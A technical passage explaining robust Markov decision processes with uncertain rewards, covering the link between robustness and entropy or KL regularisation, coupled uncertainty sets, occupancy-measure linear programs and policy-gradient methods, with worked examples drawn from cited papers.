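Suppose a state has two actions with nominal rewards 0.5 and 0, both actions lead to the same next state, and the errors lie in a Euclidean ball of radius 1. If the agent plays the better action with probability $x$, its worst expected reward is

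$$0.5x - \sqrt{x^2 + (1-x)^2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(2x-1)^2 = 1/7$, so $x \approx 0.69$. The worst-case expected reward is $-0.41$, compared with $-0.46$ for an even mixture and $-0.5$ for always playing the better action. The adversary lowers the two rewards by 0.91 and 0.41, so both become $-0.41$.

For a general gap $\delta$ between the rewards and a radius $\alpha$, the same calculation gives

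$$x = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\delta}{2\sqrt{2\alpha^2 - \delta^2}} \quad \text{for } 0 \le \delta \le \alpha.$$

When $\delta \ge \alpha$, the agent always plays the better action, because the adversary cannot push that action's reward below the other action's nominal reward.

With more actions, it is easier to let the adversary move first, which does not change the result because the ball is convex. Let $Q(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$. The adversary wants the agent's best option to be as bad as possible, so it lowers the highest Q-values to a common level $x$ and leaves the rest alone. The level it can afford satisfies

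$$\sum_{a:\, Q(s,a) > x} \left(Q(s,a) - x\right)^p = \alpha_s^p,$$

and $x$ is the output of the robust optimality operator at $s$. Kumar and colleagues solve this equation by binary search for general $p$, and exactly for $p = 1$, $2$ and $\infty$. For finite $p$, the agent plays each action above the level with probability proportional to $(Q(s,a) - x)^{p-1}$. A Euclidean ball makes the probabilities proportional to the margins, which are 0.91 and 0.41 in the example. A ball in the 1-norm makes them equal.

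Actions below the level get probability zero. In the example, a third action with a nominal reward of $-0.5$ would go unused. Entropy regularisation behaves differently, since it gives every action a positive probability however bad the action is. The table compares the Euclidean ball of radius 1 with an entropy bonus of weight 1:

| Gap between the nominal rewards | Probability of the better action, Euclidean ball | Probability of the better action, entropy bonus |
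|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 |

### Support functions and regularised decision processes

The ball is a special case of a more general formula. The support function of a set $C$ is

$$\sigma_C(y) = \max_{x \in C} \langle x, y \rangle,$$

which measures how far the set extends in the direction $y$. For a ball of radius $\alpha$ it equals $\alpha\|y\|_q$. Let $\mathcal{E}_s$ be the set of plausible reward errors at state $s$. Minimising the expected error is the same as maximising its negative, so

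$$\min_{e \in \mathcal{E}_s} \langle \pi_s, e \rangle = -\sigma_{\mathcal{E}_s}(-\pi_s).$$

A regularised MDP subtracts a convex function $\Omega_s(\pi_s)$ of the action probabilities from the ordinary Bellman update at each state. Geist and colleagues developed this framework in 2019 to cover many existing algorithms. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021), Derman, Geist and Mannor proved that a robust MDP with an s-rectangular reward set is a regularised MDP with $\Omega_s(\pi_s) = \sigma_{\mathcal{E}_s}(-\pi_s)$. Their proof uses Fenchel–Rockafellar duality, but the rearrangement above is enough when the transitions are known. A single ball around the whole reward table instead gives a penalty on the occupancy measure.

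The equivalence needs a small qualification because their definition of a regularised MDP requires $\Omega_s$ to be strongly convex, which guarantees a unique optimal policy. The Euclidean norm meets this requirement on the probability simplex. However, the average radius of an sa-rectangular set is linear, and the penalty for $p = \infty$ is constant, so in those cases two actions can tie and the optimal policy need not be unique.

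The formula also helps agents that learn by policy gradient, meaning that they adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the return. For Euclidean balls, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, show that the only change to the ordinary gradient is to replace each action's Q-value with

$$Q(s,a) - \alpha_s \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\|\pi_s\|_2}.$$

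The subtracted term is the amount by which the adversary lowers that action's reward. The agent can therefore learn a robust policy from experience in the nominal model, without simulating any other model in the set.

### Is entropy regularisation reward robustness?

Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, usually to encourage exploration. In the 2023 paper, Derman and colleagues looked for reward sets that reproduce this bonus and two related penalties. The sets put a lower limit on the error of each reward and no upper limit:

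| Penalty | Formula | Lowest plausible error in $r(s,a)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Shannon entropy | $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s)$ | $\ln \frac{1}{\pi(a \mid s)}$ |
| KL divergence from a reference policy $d$ | $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{d(a)}$ | $\ln \frac{d(a)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$ |
| Negative Tsallis entropy | $\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \pi_s \rVert_2^2 - 1\right)$ | $\frac{1 - \pi(a \mid s)}{2}$ |

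We can check the first row by setting every error to its lower limit. The expected error is then $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln(1/\pi(a \mid s))$, which is the entropy. The lack of an upper limit does not affect the worst case.

A more serious problem is that the sets depend on the policy. A designer's beliefs about the true reward should not change because the agent has changed its behaviour. Any penalty $f(\pi_s)$ can also be represented this way, by setting the lowest error for every action to $-f(\pi_s)$. The sets in the table reproduce the right objective, but this does not prove that the resulting policy is the best one for some fixed range of rewards.

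For the KL divergence, such a range exists. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derived it for a penalty of $1/\beta$ times the divergence. At each state it contains the errors that satisfy

$$\sum_a d(a)\, e^{-\beta e(a)} \le 1.$$

The policy does not appear in this inequality. To see that the set gives the right penalty, take any policy and any error vector in the set. Since the logarithm is concave,

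$$-\beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, e(a) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_s, d) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \frac{d(a)\, e^{-\beta e(a)}}{\pi(a \mid s)} \le \ln \sum_a d(a)\, e^{-\beta e(a)} \le 0.$$

So the expected error is at least $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_s, d)/\beta$. If all action probabilities are positive, the adversary attains this bound with $e(a) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{d(a)}$. At $\beta = 1$, the fixed set is the union of the policy-dependent KL sets over all policies. Derman and colleagues warn that a larger set may give more conservative results with approximate solvers, although the exact worst case is the same.

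KL regularisation is robust optimisation over a fixed, s-rectangular reward set. The set has no upper bound, but it is bounded below if $d$ gives every action a positive probability, and this lower bound is enough for the contraction proof. The robust optimality operator becomes a soft maximum, $\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_a d(a)\, e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$.

With nominal rewards 0.5 and 0, $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, the agent plays the better action with probability 0.62. The adversary lowers that action's reward by 0.22 and raises the other's by 0.28, so that both equal 0.28. The policy's guaranteed expected reward is therefore 0.28, compared with 0.31 under the nominal rewards. An agent that trains with the penalty but afterwards always takes its most probable action loses this guarantee, and its worst-case expected reward over the same set is $0.5 - \ln 2 \approx -0.19$.

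### What the guarantee covers

The adversary in this set cannot lower the reward of every action at a state. If every error were negative, every term $e^{-\beta e(a)}$ would exceed 1 and so would their average, which the set does not allow. Brekelmans and colleagues plotted the worst-case rewards in a gridworld with a reward of 5 for a pill and −1 for stepping into water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowered the reward for moving towards it and raised the reward for moving towards the water.

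Reward models can also make errors that this set excludes. If a model overrates both actions in the example by 0.3, the policy's true expected reward is about 0.01, below the guaranteed 0.28. A Euclidean ball of radius 1 includes this error. In a longer task, overrating every action at a state could lead the policy to visit that state more often, and a KL penalty at that state doesn't guarantee against this.

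Shannon entropy gives the same optimal policy as the KL divergence from a uniform reference, because the two objectives differ by a constant, $(\ln n)/\beta$ per step for $n$ actions. But the implied guarantee is different. In the example, the entropy-regularised value is 0.97, which is higher than either nominal reward. It is a valid lower bound only for reward functions that satisfy $\sum_a e^{-\beta e(a)} \le 1$, all of which have higher rewards than the nominal function. The nominal function does not satisfy this condition, since zero errors give a sum of $n$.

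According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Eysenbach and Levine used this constraint in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2022) and concluded that stronger regularisation might make a policy less robust. Including the reference policy removes both oddities, because the set then contains the nominal reward and grows as the penalty gets stronger. In the limit of a very strong penalty, the set contains all errors whose average under the reference policy is not negative. With a very weak penalty, no reward can fall below its nominal value.

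Eysenbach and Levine also considered uncertain transitions. Derman and colleagues object that this analysis treats reward and transition errors separately, so it does not cover an adversary who changes both. They also object that it proves only weak duality for transitions.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove an earlier, more general result in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*. It covers any concave objective over occupancy measures, including imitation of an expert. The optimal value of such an objective equals that of a problem in which an adversary may choose any bounded reward function but incurs a convex penalty for its choice. The result is less useful to a designer because it does not by itself specify a set of rewards on which the policy has a guaranteed return.

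They also prove that the regularised policy is optimal under the adversary's reward function. That sounds like a strong property, but under a condition that entropy regularisation meets, they show that this reward function has the form

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

Under such a reward, every action at $s$ has the Q-value $V(s)$, so every policy is optimal and the result doesn't single out the regularised policy. That policy's robustness comes from the max-min problem as a whole, as in the earlier example where the agent had to mix two equally good actions.

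The regularisation weight and the reference policy determine the set of reward errors to which an entropy-regularised policy is robust. A designer who tunes the weight for exploration also chooses a reward set, without checking that it contains the true reward.

### How much time the closed forms save

Derman and colleagues measured the saving on a 5 × 5 gridworld with two goals, worth 10 and 1. They evaluated the uniform policy with $\gamma = 0.9$ and repeated each run with five random seeds. The uncertainty set was sa-rectangular, with a radius of 0.00001 for transitions and 0.001 for rewards. The robust baseline used a general-purpose solver to find the minimum in every update.

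| Task | Ordinary MDP | Closed-form penalty | Robust baseline with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the uniform policy | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Finding the best policy | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 118.6 s |

The closed form was 2,740 times as fast as a general-purpose solver at policy evaluation and gave the same values. The comparison did not include faster specialised methods for robust MDPs. If only the rewards had been uncertain, the baseline would have needed to find the worst rewards just once. In later experiments with neural networks on three simulated control tasks, a robust learning step took about nine times as long as a step with the closed form.

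Kumar and colleagues ran a similar test on randomly generated problems, again with uncertain rewards and transitions. For 10 states, 10 actions and s-rectangular balls in the 1-norm, value iteration took about 73,000 times as long as for an ordinary MDP when it used linear programming, and 1.4 times as long when it used their closed form. For $p = 10$, which requires binary search, it took 33 times as long.

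### Why uncertain transitions need a small radius

For Euclidean balls around both the nominal rewards and the nominal transitions, with radii $\alpha^r_s$ and $\alpha^P_s$, the operator of Derman and colleagues is

$$(T v)(s) = (T^\pi_0 v)(s) - \alpha^r_s \|\pi_s\|_2 - \gamma \alpha^P_s \|v\|_2\, \|\pi_s\|_2,$$

where $T^\pi_0$ is the ordinary operator for the nominal model. They call the result a twice regularised MDP, because the last term penalises the values as well as the policy. Unlike the reward penalty, this term does not cancel when we compare two value functions $u$ and $v$. It can add up to $\gamma \alpha^P_s \sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}\, \|u - v\|_\infty$ to their distance, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. The proof therefore gives a contraction only if

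$$\gamma\left(1 + \alpha^P_s \sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}\right) < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \alpha^P_s < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}}.$$

For 25 states and $\gamma = 0.9$ the limit is 0.022. For 10,000 states and $\gamma = 0.99$ it is about 0.0001.

The robust operator restricted to valid transition probabilities contracts without any such limit, whereas the ball also contains vectors that do not sum to one. For example, consider an MDP with one state, one action, a reward of $-1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha^P = 0.2$. The agent can only stay where it is, so its transition is certain and the value is $-10$. But the penalty lets the adversary use a "probability" of 1.2. For negative $v$ the update becomes $-1 + 1.08v$, and value iteration from zero goes to minus infinity.

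Kumar and colleagues correct this by requiring the transition errors for each action to sum to zero. The norm of $v$ in the penalty then becomes $\min_c \|v - c\mathbf{1}\|_q$, which measures only how much the values differ between states. In the one-state example it is zero, as it should be. The operator then contracts with modulus $\gamma$, provided the radius is also small enough to keep every probability nonnegative.

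Derman and colleagues need a second limit on the radius to make their operator monotone, and they write that its interpretation is unclear. They state the limit as a minimum over nonnegative unit vectors, which equals the smallest nominal transition probability from $s$. A radius below this value keeps all the perturbed probabilities nonnegative. In a gridworld where the agent can move only to neighbouring squares, most transition probabilities are zero, so no positive radius meets the condition. Kumar and colleagues handle this case by allowing no error on impossible transitions.

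## Rewards linked across states: what the recursion gets wrong and what replaces it

On an s-rectangular set, the fixed points of the robust Bellman operators are the true worst-case values. But lists of candidate rewards, learned reward models and single norm balls usually give coupled sets, where the reward at one state limits the rewards at others. The operators still contract on these sets, but their fixed points can be far below the true worst-case values. If only the rewards are uncertain, the designer can avoid this by optimising over occupancy measures instead of value functions.

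### What the fixed points measure

Gadot and colleagues prove that if $\mathcal{R}$ is closed and bounded, the fixed points of $T^\pi_{\mathcal{R}}$ and $T_{\mathcal{R}}$ are, respectively, the robust value function and the optimal robust value function for the rectangular hull $C(\mathcal{R})$.

1. The set and its hull assign the same reward vectors to each state, so $T^\pi_{\mathcal{R}} v = T^\pi_{C(\mathcal{R})} v$ for every $\pi$ and $v$.
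2. Maximising both sides over the action probabilities at each state gives $T_{\mathcal{R}} v = T_{C(\mathcal{R})} v$. Equal operators have equal fixed points.
3. The hull is s-rectangular, and it is closed and bounded because every $\mathcal{R}_s$ is. By the theorem for rectangular sets, the fixed points are the robust values for the hull.

The paper credits Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem with the same result for uncertain transitions. It also says that the robust value function on a non-rectangular set is not a fixed point of the operator. This is too strong, because the robust values for a coupled set and its hull can coincide, as they do when all rewards are revenues in a currency with an uncertain exchange rate.

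### An adversary who chooses again at every step

The fixed point is also the exact worst-case value in a different problem, where the adversary sees the current state at every step and picks a new reward function from $\mathcal{R}$ before the agent acts. Whatever it picks in state $s$, the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ is at least $\rho^\pi(s)$, so the value of $\pi$ is at least the fixed point of $T^\pi_{\mathcal{R}}$. The adversary can achieve this bound by always picking a reward function that is worst for $\pi$ in the current state.

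Grand-Clément proves the corresponding result for uncertain transitions and shows that some stationary policy is then optimal, even if the set is not convex. When rewards can change at every step, an agent can't use past rewards to predict future ones. In the earlier example with one state, two candidate rewards and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that sees its rewards can guarantee 9.5 against an adversary who must keep its first choice. If the adversary can choose again at every step, the best guarantee is the fixed point, 5.

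The timing of the choice matters a great deal in the A-B loop with rewards $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. Here $\gamma = 0.5$ and the agent starts in either state with equal probability:

| When the adversary chooses | Worst-case return |
|---|---|
| Once, before the agent starts | 1 |
| At every step, before seeing the current state | 1/2 |
| At every step, after seeing the current state | 0 |

In the second row, the adversary does not know where the agent starts, so the first expected reward is $1/2$. After that, it can work out each state from the previous one and set every reward to 0.

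Rewards that change at random don't increase the agent's expected loss unless the changes depend on its state. McMahan, Gordon and Blum point out in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003) that drawing a cost function once from a fixed distribution gives the same expected cost as drawing a new one at every step.

Whether the recursion is too pessimistic therefore depends on why the reward is uncertain. If an opponent can react to the agent's position, the fixed point may be the right value. If people have fixed preferences that the designer knows imperfectly, the recursion assumes too strong an adversary. Gadot and colleagues write that a robust agent can handle rewards that vary arbitrarily over time within the set. This holds for the guarantee over the hull but fails for the robust return over a coupled set, as the table shows.

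### A policy that is worse under every plausible reward

If the adversary must keep its first choice, the A-B loop guarantees $2/3$ from either state. Now give the agent a second action in both states, an exit that pays 0.2 and ends the process. Since the worst reward for staying is 0 in each state, the fixed-point equations of the optimality operator are

$$v(A) = \max\{0.5\, v(B),\ 0.2\}, \qquad v(B) = \max\{0.5\, v(A),\ 0.2\}.$$

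The solution is 0.2 in both states. Staying for one more step is worth only 0.1 in this calculation, so the greedy policy exits immediately.

| Policy, starting in A | Return under $(1,0)$ | Return under $(0,1)$ | Value in the recursion without the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the loop | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Exit immediately | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |

Staying is better under both reward functions, so no belief about which one is true could justify exiting. Lowering the exit reward does not fix the error, because for any positive exit reward $e$ the recursion values staying at $0.5e$ and the greedy policy still exits. Exiting from A is the right choice only if $e$ is greater than $2/3$.

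A policy that maximises the robust return cannot be worse than another policy under every candidate reward, because the other policy's lowest return would then be higher. Grand-Clément states this as a Pareto optimality result, and adds that such a policy can still tie with another under one candidate and do worse under a second.

### How the error grows with the number of states

We can calculate the excess pessimism exactly when the uncertainty set is a norm ball. Such sets are common, and *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as the simplest choice. If the set is a single Euclidean ball of radius $\alpha$ around the nominal rewards, and the agent has one action and visits $n$ states equally often, then each state has occupancy $1/(n(1-\gamma))$.

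The worst reward function in the ball lowers every reward by $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, since $n$ errors of this size have a combined Euclidean norm of $\alpha$. The recursion uses the hull, where the adversary can lower every reward by the full $\alpha$. The reductions in return are

$$\text{true: } \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}\,(1-\gamma)}, \qquad \text{recursion: } \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}.$$

The recursion's penalty is $\sqrt{n}$ times too large. With 100 states, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$, it subtracts 10 from the return, but the worst case lowers the return by only 1. For a ball in the $p$-norm the factor is $n^{1/p}$, which is $n$ for $p = 1$. For $p = \infty$ the penalty is exact, because the ball is a box of independent intervals.

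Dividing the radius at each state by $\sqrt{n}$ would correct the penalty in this example, but the smaller set excludes reward functions with a large error at a single state. If the agent spends almost all its time in one state, the adversary can concentrate the whole error there, and the true penalty is close to $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$. The recursion with the smaller radius would then underestimate the penalty by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$.

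### The best policy can depend on the start

Coupling also removes the guarantee that one policy is best from every starting state. In an example from Grand-Clément, $\gamma = 0$, so only the first reward counts, and an unknown number $t$ between 0 and 1 determines the rewards in two states. In the first state, the agent's best action gives a reward of $1-t$, and the other action always gives $-1$. In the second state, the agent chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of $2t-1$.

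| Policy in the second state | Guarantee when starting there | Guarantee when starting in either state with equal probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always gamble | −1 | 0 |
| Gamble half the time | −1/2 | 1/4 |

The gamble gives a high reward when $t$ is high, which is when the first state gives a low one. It therefore insures an agent that might start in the first state against that low reward. An agent that is certain to start in the second state doesn't face that risk, so it should accept 0.

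The recursion gives each state a value of 0, which is the correct guarantee for an agent that knows where it starts. The average of these values over a uniform start is also 0, but the best guarantee from that start is $1/4$.

The same conflict can arise in the middle of a task. Set $\gamma = 0.5$ and add an initial step with no reward, after which the agent lands in one of the two states with equal probability, collects one reward and stops. The best plan gambles half the time in the second state and guarantees $1/8$. If the agent recomputes its policy when it reaches that state, it accepts 0 there, and its guarantee from the start falls to 0. The ordinary Bellman recursion can work backwards from later states because the best plan from the start is still best when the agent reaches them, but this may not be true on a coupled set.

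### Optimising over occupancy measures

The robust return depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure, so the designer can optimise over occupancy measures directly:

$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \langle \mu, r \rangle,$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the polytope that the flow equations describe. The inner minimum is a concave function of $\mu$, because it is a minimum of linear functions. Every local maximum over $\mathcal{Q}$ is therefore a global one, whether or not the reward set is rectangular.

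For a finite list of candidates $r_1, \dots, r_K$, this is a linear program:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\mu,\, t}\quad & t \\
\text{subject to}\quad & t \le \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_k(s,a) && \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K, \\
& \sum_a \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu(s,a) && \text{for every } s', \\
& \mu \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

At the optimum, $t$ is the guaranteed return, and the stationary policy with occupancy measure $\mu$ attains it.

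We can solve the exit example this way. Let the agent start in A, let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the occupancies of staying in the loop, and let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be those of exiting. The flow equations are

$$x_A + e_A = 1 + 0.5\, x_B, \qquad x_B + e_B = 0.5\, x_A.$$

Since $x_B$ is at most half of $x_A$, the worse candidate is $(0,1)$, which gives a return of $x_B + 0.2(e_A + e_B)$. Solving the flow equations for $x_B$ turns this into

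$$t = \tfrac{2}{3} - 0.47\, e_A - 1.13\, e_B,$$

with rounded coefficients. Any exit lowers the guarantee, so the best policy always stays and $t = 2/3$.

Restricting the program to stationary policies does not lower the optimal robust return, because every history-dependent policy has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same robust return, as some stationary policy. Grand-Clément gives this proof, which does not require $\mathcal{R}$ to be convex.

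Gadot and colleagues assume convexity and use a different proof. They look for a stationary policy that has the same state-action probabilities as the original policy at every step, but such a policy may not exist. For example, if an agent takes one action on its first visit to a state and another on every later visit, no stationary policy matches its probabilities at every step. A stationary policy can still match the discounted sums of these probabilities, and the return depends only on those sums.

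### Planning around hidden sensors

McMahan and colleagues used a linear program of this kind to plan paths for a robot playing laser tag in a mapped building. An opponent had placed a sensor in one of four locations, facing one of eight directions, and the robot wanted to spend as little time as possible in view. Each placement gave one candidate cost function. The best plan randomised over several routes, while the opponent's best strategy put about 99% of its probability on four of the 32 placements.

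They also developed a faster algorithm that uses an ordinary MDP solver as a subroutine. In terms of rewards, it starts with any weighted average of the candidates and works as follows:

1. Solve the ordinary MDP for the current average and add its optimal policy to a list.
2. Find the weights on the candidates that are worst for an agent restricted to mixtures of the listed policies. This is a small linear program.
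3. Repeat with the new weights until the solver returns a policy that is already on the list.

The optimal return in step 1 is an upper bound on the best robust return, and the value in step 2 is a lower bound, so the designer can stop early with a known bound on the error. In the exit example, an even average of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ makes staying optimal. The worst candidate for that policy is $(0,1)$. Staying is also optimal under that candidate, so the algorithm stops with a value of $2/3$. On the path-planning problems, this algorithm and a variant for long lists of candidates were at least ten times as fast as solving the full linear program directly.

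The long-list variant also uses a solver for the opponent's best response, so it never has to write out the whole list. For example, placing two sensors among 100 possible locations gives 4,950 candidates.

The method assumes that the robot cannot tell when a sensor detects it. If it could, the task would become a partially observable MDP with the true cost function as the hidden state, which is much harder to solve. The assumption also suits games in which the robot notices the sensor only after it has lost.

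### Strong duality and one shared mixture

If $\mathcal{R}$ is closed, bounded and convex, strong duality holds even on a coupled set, so the optimal value is the same whether the agent or the adversary commits first. The minimax theorem applies because $\mathcal{Q}$ and $\mathcal{R}$ are both convex and $\langle \mu, r \rangle$ is linear in each argument. The proof must be in terms of occupancy measures because the return need not be concave in the policy's action probabilities.

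For a finite list, averaging the candidates makes the set convex without changing any policy's robust return. The dual of the linear program then describes the adversary's side:

$$\min_{v,\lambda} \sum_s p_0(s)\, v(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(s) \ge \sum_k \lambda(k)\, r_k(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \ \text{ for all } s, a,$$

where the weights $\lambda(k)$ are nonnegative and sum to one. The earlier linear program for the fixed point of $T_{\mathcal{R}}$ has the same constraints, except that its adversary chooses separate weights $\lambda_s$ in every state. Requiring one set of weights for all states is enough to correct the recursion's pessimism.

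In the exit example with a start in A, the adversary's best shared choice puts all the weight on $(0,1)$, which gives $v(A) = 2/3$ and $v(B) = 4/3$. If the adversary can choose separate weights for each state, it can use $(0,1)$ in A and $(1,0)$ in B, and both values drop to 0.2.

The shared weights also explain why the starting distribution $p_0$ now matters. A mixture that lowers the value in A may raise it in B, so the mixture that minimises the expected value depends on how likely each state is under $p_0$. With separate weights, one choice minimises the value in every state at once, whatever $p_0$ is.

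The same approach works for other sets. If $\mathcal{R}$ is a polytope, replacing the inner minimisation with its dual again gives a linear program. If finitely many convex constraints describe $\mathcal{R}$ and duality holds for the inner problem, the result is a convex program.

### Why uncertain transitions are harder

A linear program finds the best robust policy for two candidate reward functions, but Grand-Clément notes that finding it for two candidate transition models is NP-hard in general.

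The difficulty is that the flow equations contain the transition probabilities, so each model has its own polytope of occupancy measures. A policy has a different occupancy measure under each model. The designer would have to choose two measures that come from the same policy, which means that

$$\frac{\mu_1(s,a)}{\sum_b \mu_1(s,b)} = \frac{\mu_2(s,a)}{\sum_b \mu_2(s,b)}$$

in every state that the policy reaches under both models. This constraint is not convex. With uncertain rewards the policy has only one occupancy measure, so the constraint never arises.

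Researchers often enlarge a coupled transition set until it is rectangular, but this makes the resulting policy more conservative. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead applies linear transformations to the states and state-action pairs. In one example, this produces a rectangular set without enlarging the original.

### One norm ball around the whole reward table

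For norm balls the inner minimum has a closed form. Let $\mathcal{R}$ contain every reward function with $\|r - r_0\|_p \le \alpha$, where the norm covers all state-action pairs together, and let $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Applying Hölder's inequality to the occupancy measure gives the robust return

$$J_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi) = J(\pi, r_0) - \alpha \|\mu^\pi\|_q.$$

For $1 < p < \infty$, the worst reward function is

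$$r^\pi(s,a) = r_0(s,a) - \alpha \left( \frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)}{\|\mu^\pi\|_q} \right)^{q-1}.$$

The adversary lowers the rewards that the agent collects most often. Gadot and colleagues call the penalty frequency regularisation. It resembles the penalties for rectangular sets, but depends on how the agent divides its time between states as well as on how it mixes actions within them:

| Reward set | Reduction in the return | How the agent can reduce it |
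|---|---|---|
| An interval for each pair | $\sum_{s,a} \mu^\pi(s,a)\, \alpha_{s,a}$ | Avoid pairs with uncertain rewards |
| A ball for each state | $\sum_s \mu^\pi(s)\, \alpha_s \lVert \pi_s \rVert_q$ | Mix actions, or avoid uncertain states |
| One ball for the whole table | $\alpha \lVert \mu^\pi \rVert_q$ | Spread visits over all pairs |

$\mu^\pi(s)$ is the total occupancy of state $s$. With $p = 1$, the single-ball penalty is $\alpha$ times the largest occupancy of any state-action pair. With $p = \infty$, the penalty is $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy, so the robust problem has the same optimal policies as the nominal one.

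In the A-B loop with nominal rewards $(1,0)$, a Euclidean ball of radius 0.3 around them and a start in A, the occupancies are $4/3$ and $2/3$, with Euclidean norm 1.49. The worst rewards are 0.73 in A and −0.13 in B, which lower the return from 1.33 to 0.89. The robust Bellman recursion would subtract 0.3 from the reward in both states and give a return of 0.73.

A robot that must reach a goal and stay there has to concentrate its visits, and the penalty discourages this even if the designer knows the goal's reward precisely. Gadot and colleagues therefore also allow a weighted norm, in which a state-action pair with weight $w(s,a)$ contributes $\mu^\pi(s,a)/w(s,a)^{1/p}$ to the penalty instead of $\mu^\pi(s,a)$. A large weight on the goal removes most of the penalty there. Every weight must be positive, because the adversary could lower a zero-weight reward without limit.

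### A corrected evaluation operator

Once we know the worst reward function for a policy, ordinary policy evaluation gives its value. The operator is

$$(T^\pi_{\text{freq}} v)(s) = (T^\pi_{r_0} v)(s) - \alpha \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \left( \frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)}{\|\mu^\pi\|_q} \right)^{q-1}.$$

The designer first computes the occupancy measure from the starting distribution and the transitions, then applies the operator repeatedly. The penalty does not depend on $v$, so the operator contracts with modulus $\gamma$. The total computation grows with the number of states and actions at the same rate as ordinary policy evaluation.

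The fixed point is the value function that Gadot and colleagues call robust. It uses the reward function that is worst for the given starting distribution, so its value in a particular state need not be the worst case for an agent starting there. In the A-B example, the fixed point is 0.89 in A and 0.31 in B, but an agent that starts in B can guarantee only 0.22, because a different reward function is then the worst.

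No matching optimality operator improves the policy one state at a time, because changing the action in one state changes how often the agent visits the others, which changes the penalty in every state. If an operator gave the best robust value in every state and its greedy policy attained that value, the policy would be best from every starting state. Such a policy may not exist when the uncertainty set couples rewards across states.

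Alternating between finding the worst reward and responding to it does not solve the problem either. Suppose there is one state with two actions whose nominal rewards are equal, and the uncertainty set is a Euclidean ball around those rewards. If the policy favours the first action, the adversary lowers that action's reward more, and the best response is to play only the second. The adversary then lowers the second reward more, and the agent switches to playing only the first. This switching continues forever, although the best robust policy mixes the actions evenly.

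### Learning by policy gradient

Gadot and colleagues instead improve the policy in small steps. The gradient of the robust return equals the ordinary policy gradient, computed with the Q-values of the current worst reward function. A small policy change may also change which reward function is worst, but this adds no term to the gradient because the current one already minimises the return.

For $1 < p < \infty$ the robust return is a smooth function of the policy. With a suitable fixed step size, the paper proves that after $k$ steps

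$$J^*_{\mathcal{R}} - J_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi_k) \le \frac{c\,|\mathcal{S}|\,\beta}{k} \left(J^*_{\mathcal{R}} - J_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi_0)\right),$$

where $J^*_{\mathcal{R}}$ is the best robust return, $\beta$ measures how quickly the gradient can change, and $c$ depends on the discount factor and on how the policies' state visits compare with the starting distribution. The proof assumes that every state has a positive starting probability. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of steps in the bound. The paper compares this with a bound for uncertain transitions in which halving the error requires 16 times as many steps.

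The constants can be very large, since the bound on $\beta$ contains a term proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a million at $\gamma = 0.99$. The proof also excludes $p = 1$, where the penalty depends on the largest occupancy and has a kink whenever two pairs tie for the largest.

In a small problem with known transitions, the designer can maximise $\langle \mu, r_0 \rangle - \alpha \|\mu\|_q$ over $\mathcal{Q}$ as a convex program, without policy gradients. Policy gradients become useful when there are too many states to list, but the agent must then estimate its occupancy measure from experience. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which also uses a reward set coupled across states, estimates this measure with a discriminator, a model trained to distinguish two sources of data.

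Gadot and colleagues train a neural network with the update

$$d(s) \leftarrow d(s) + \eta \left[ \mathbf{1}\{s \text{ starts a run}\} + \gamma\, d(s') - d(s) \right],$$

where $s'$ is the state after $s$ and $\eta$ is the step size. This update has the direction of time reversed. The flow equation computes a state's occupancy from the states before it, but the update uses the state after it. Suppose the agent starts in A, moves to B and stays there, with $\gamma = 0.5$. The true occupancies are 1 in both states, while the update converges to 1 in A and 0 in B, so the agent would receive no penalty for the time it spends in B. The paper's theorem about computing the occupancy measure is unaffected, because its proof uses the correct direction.

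### What the experiments measured

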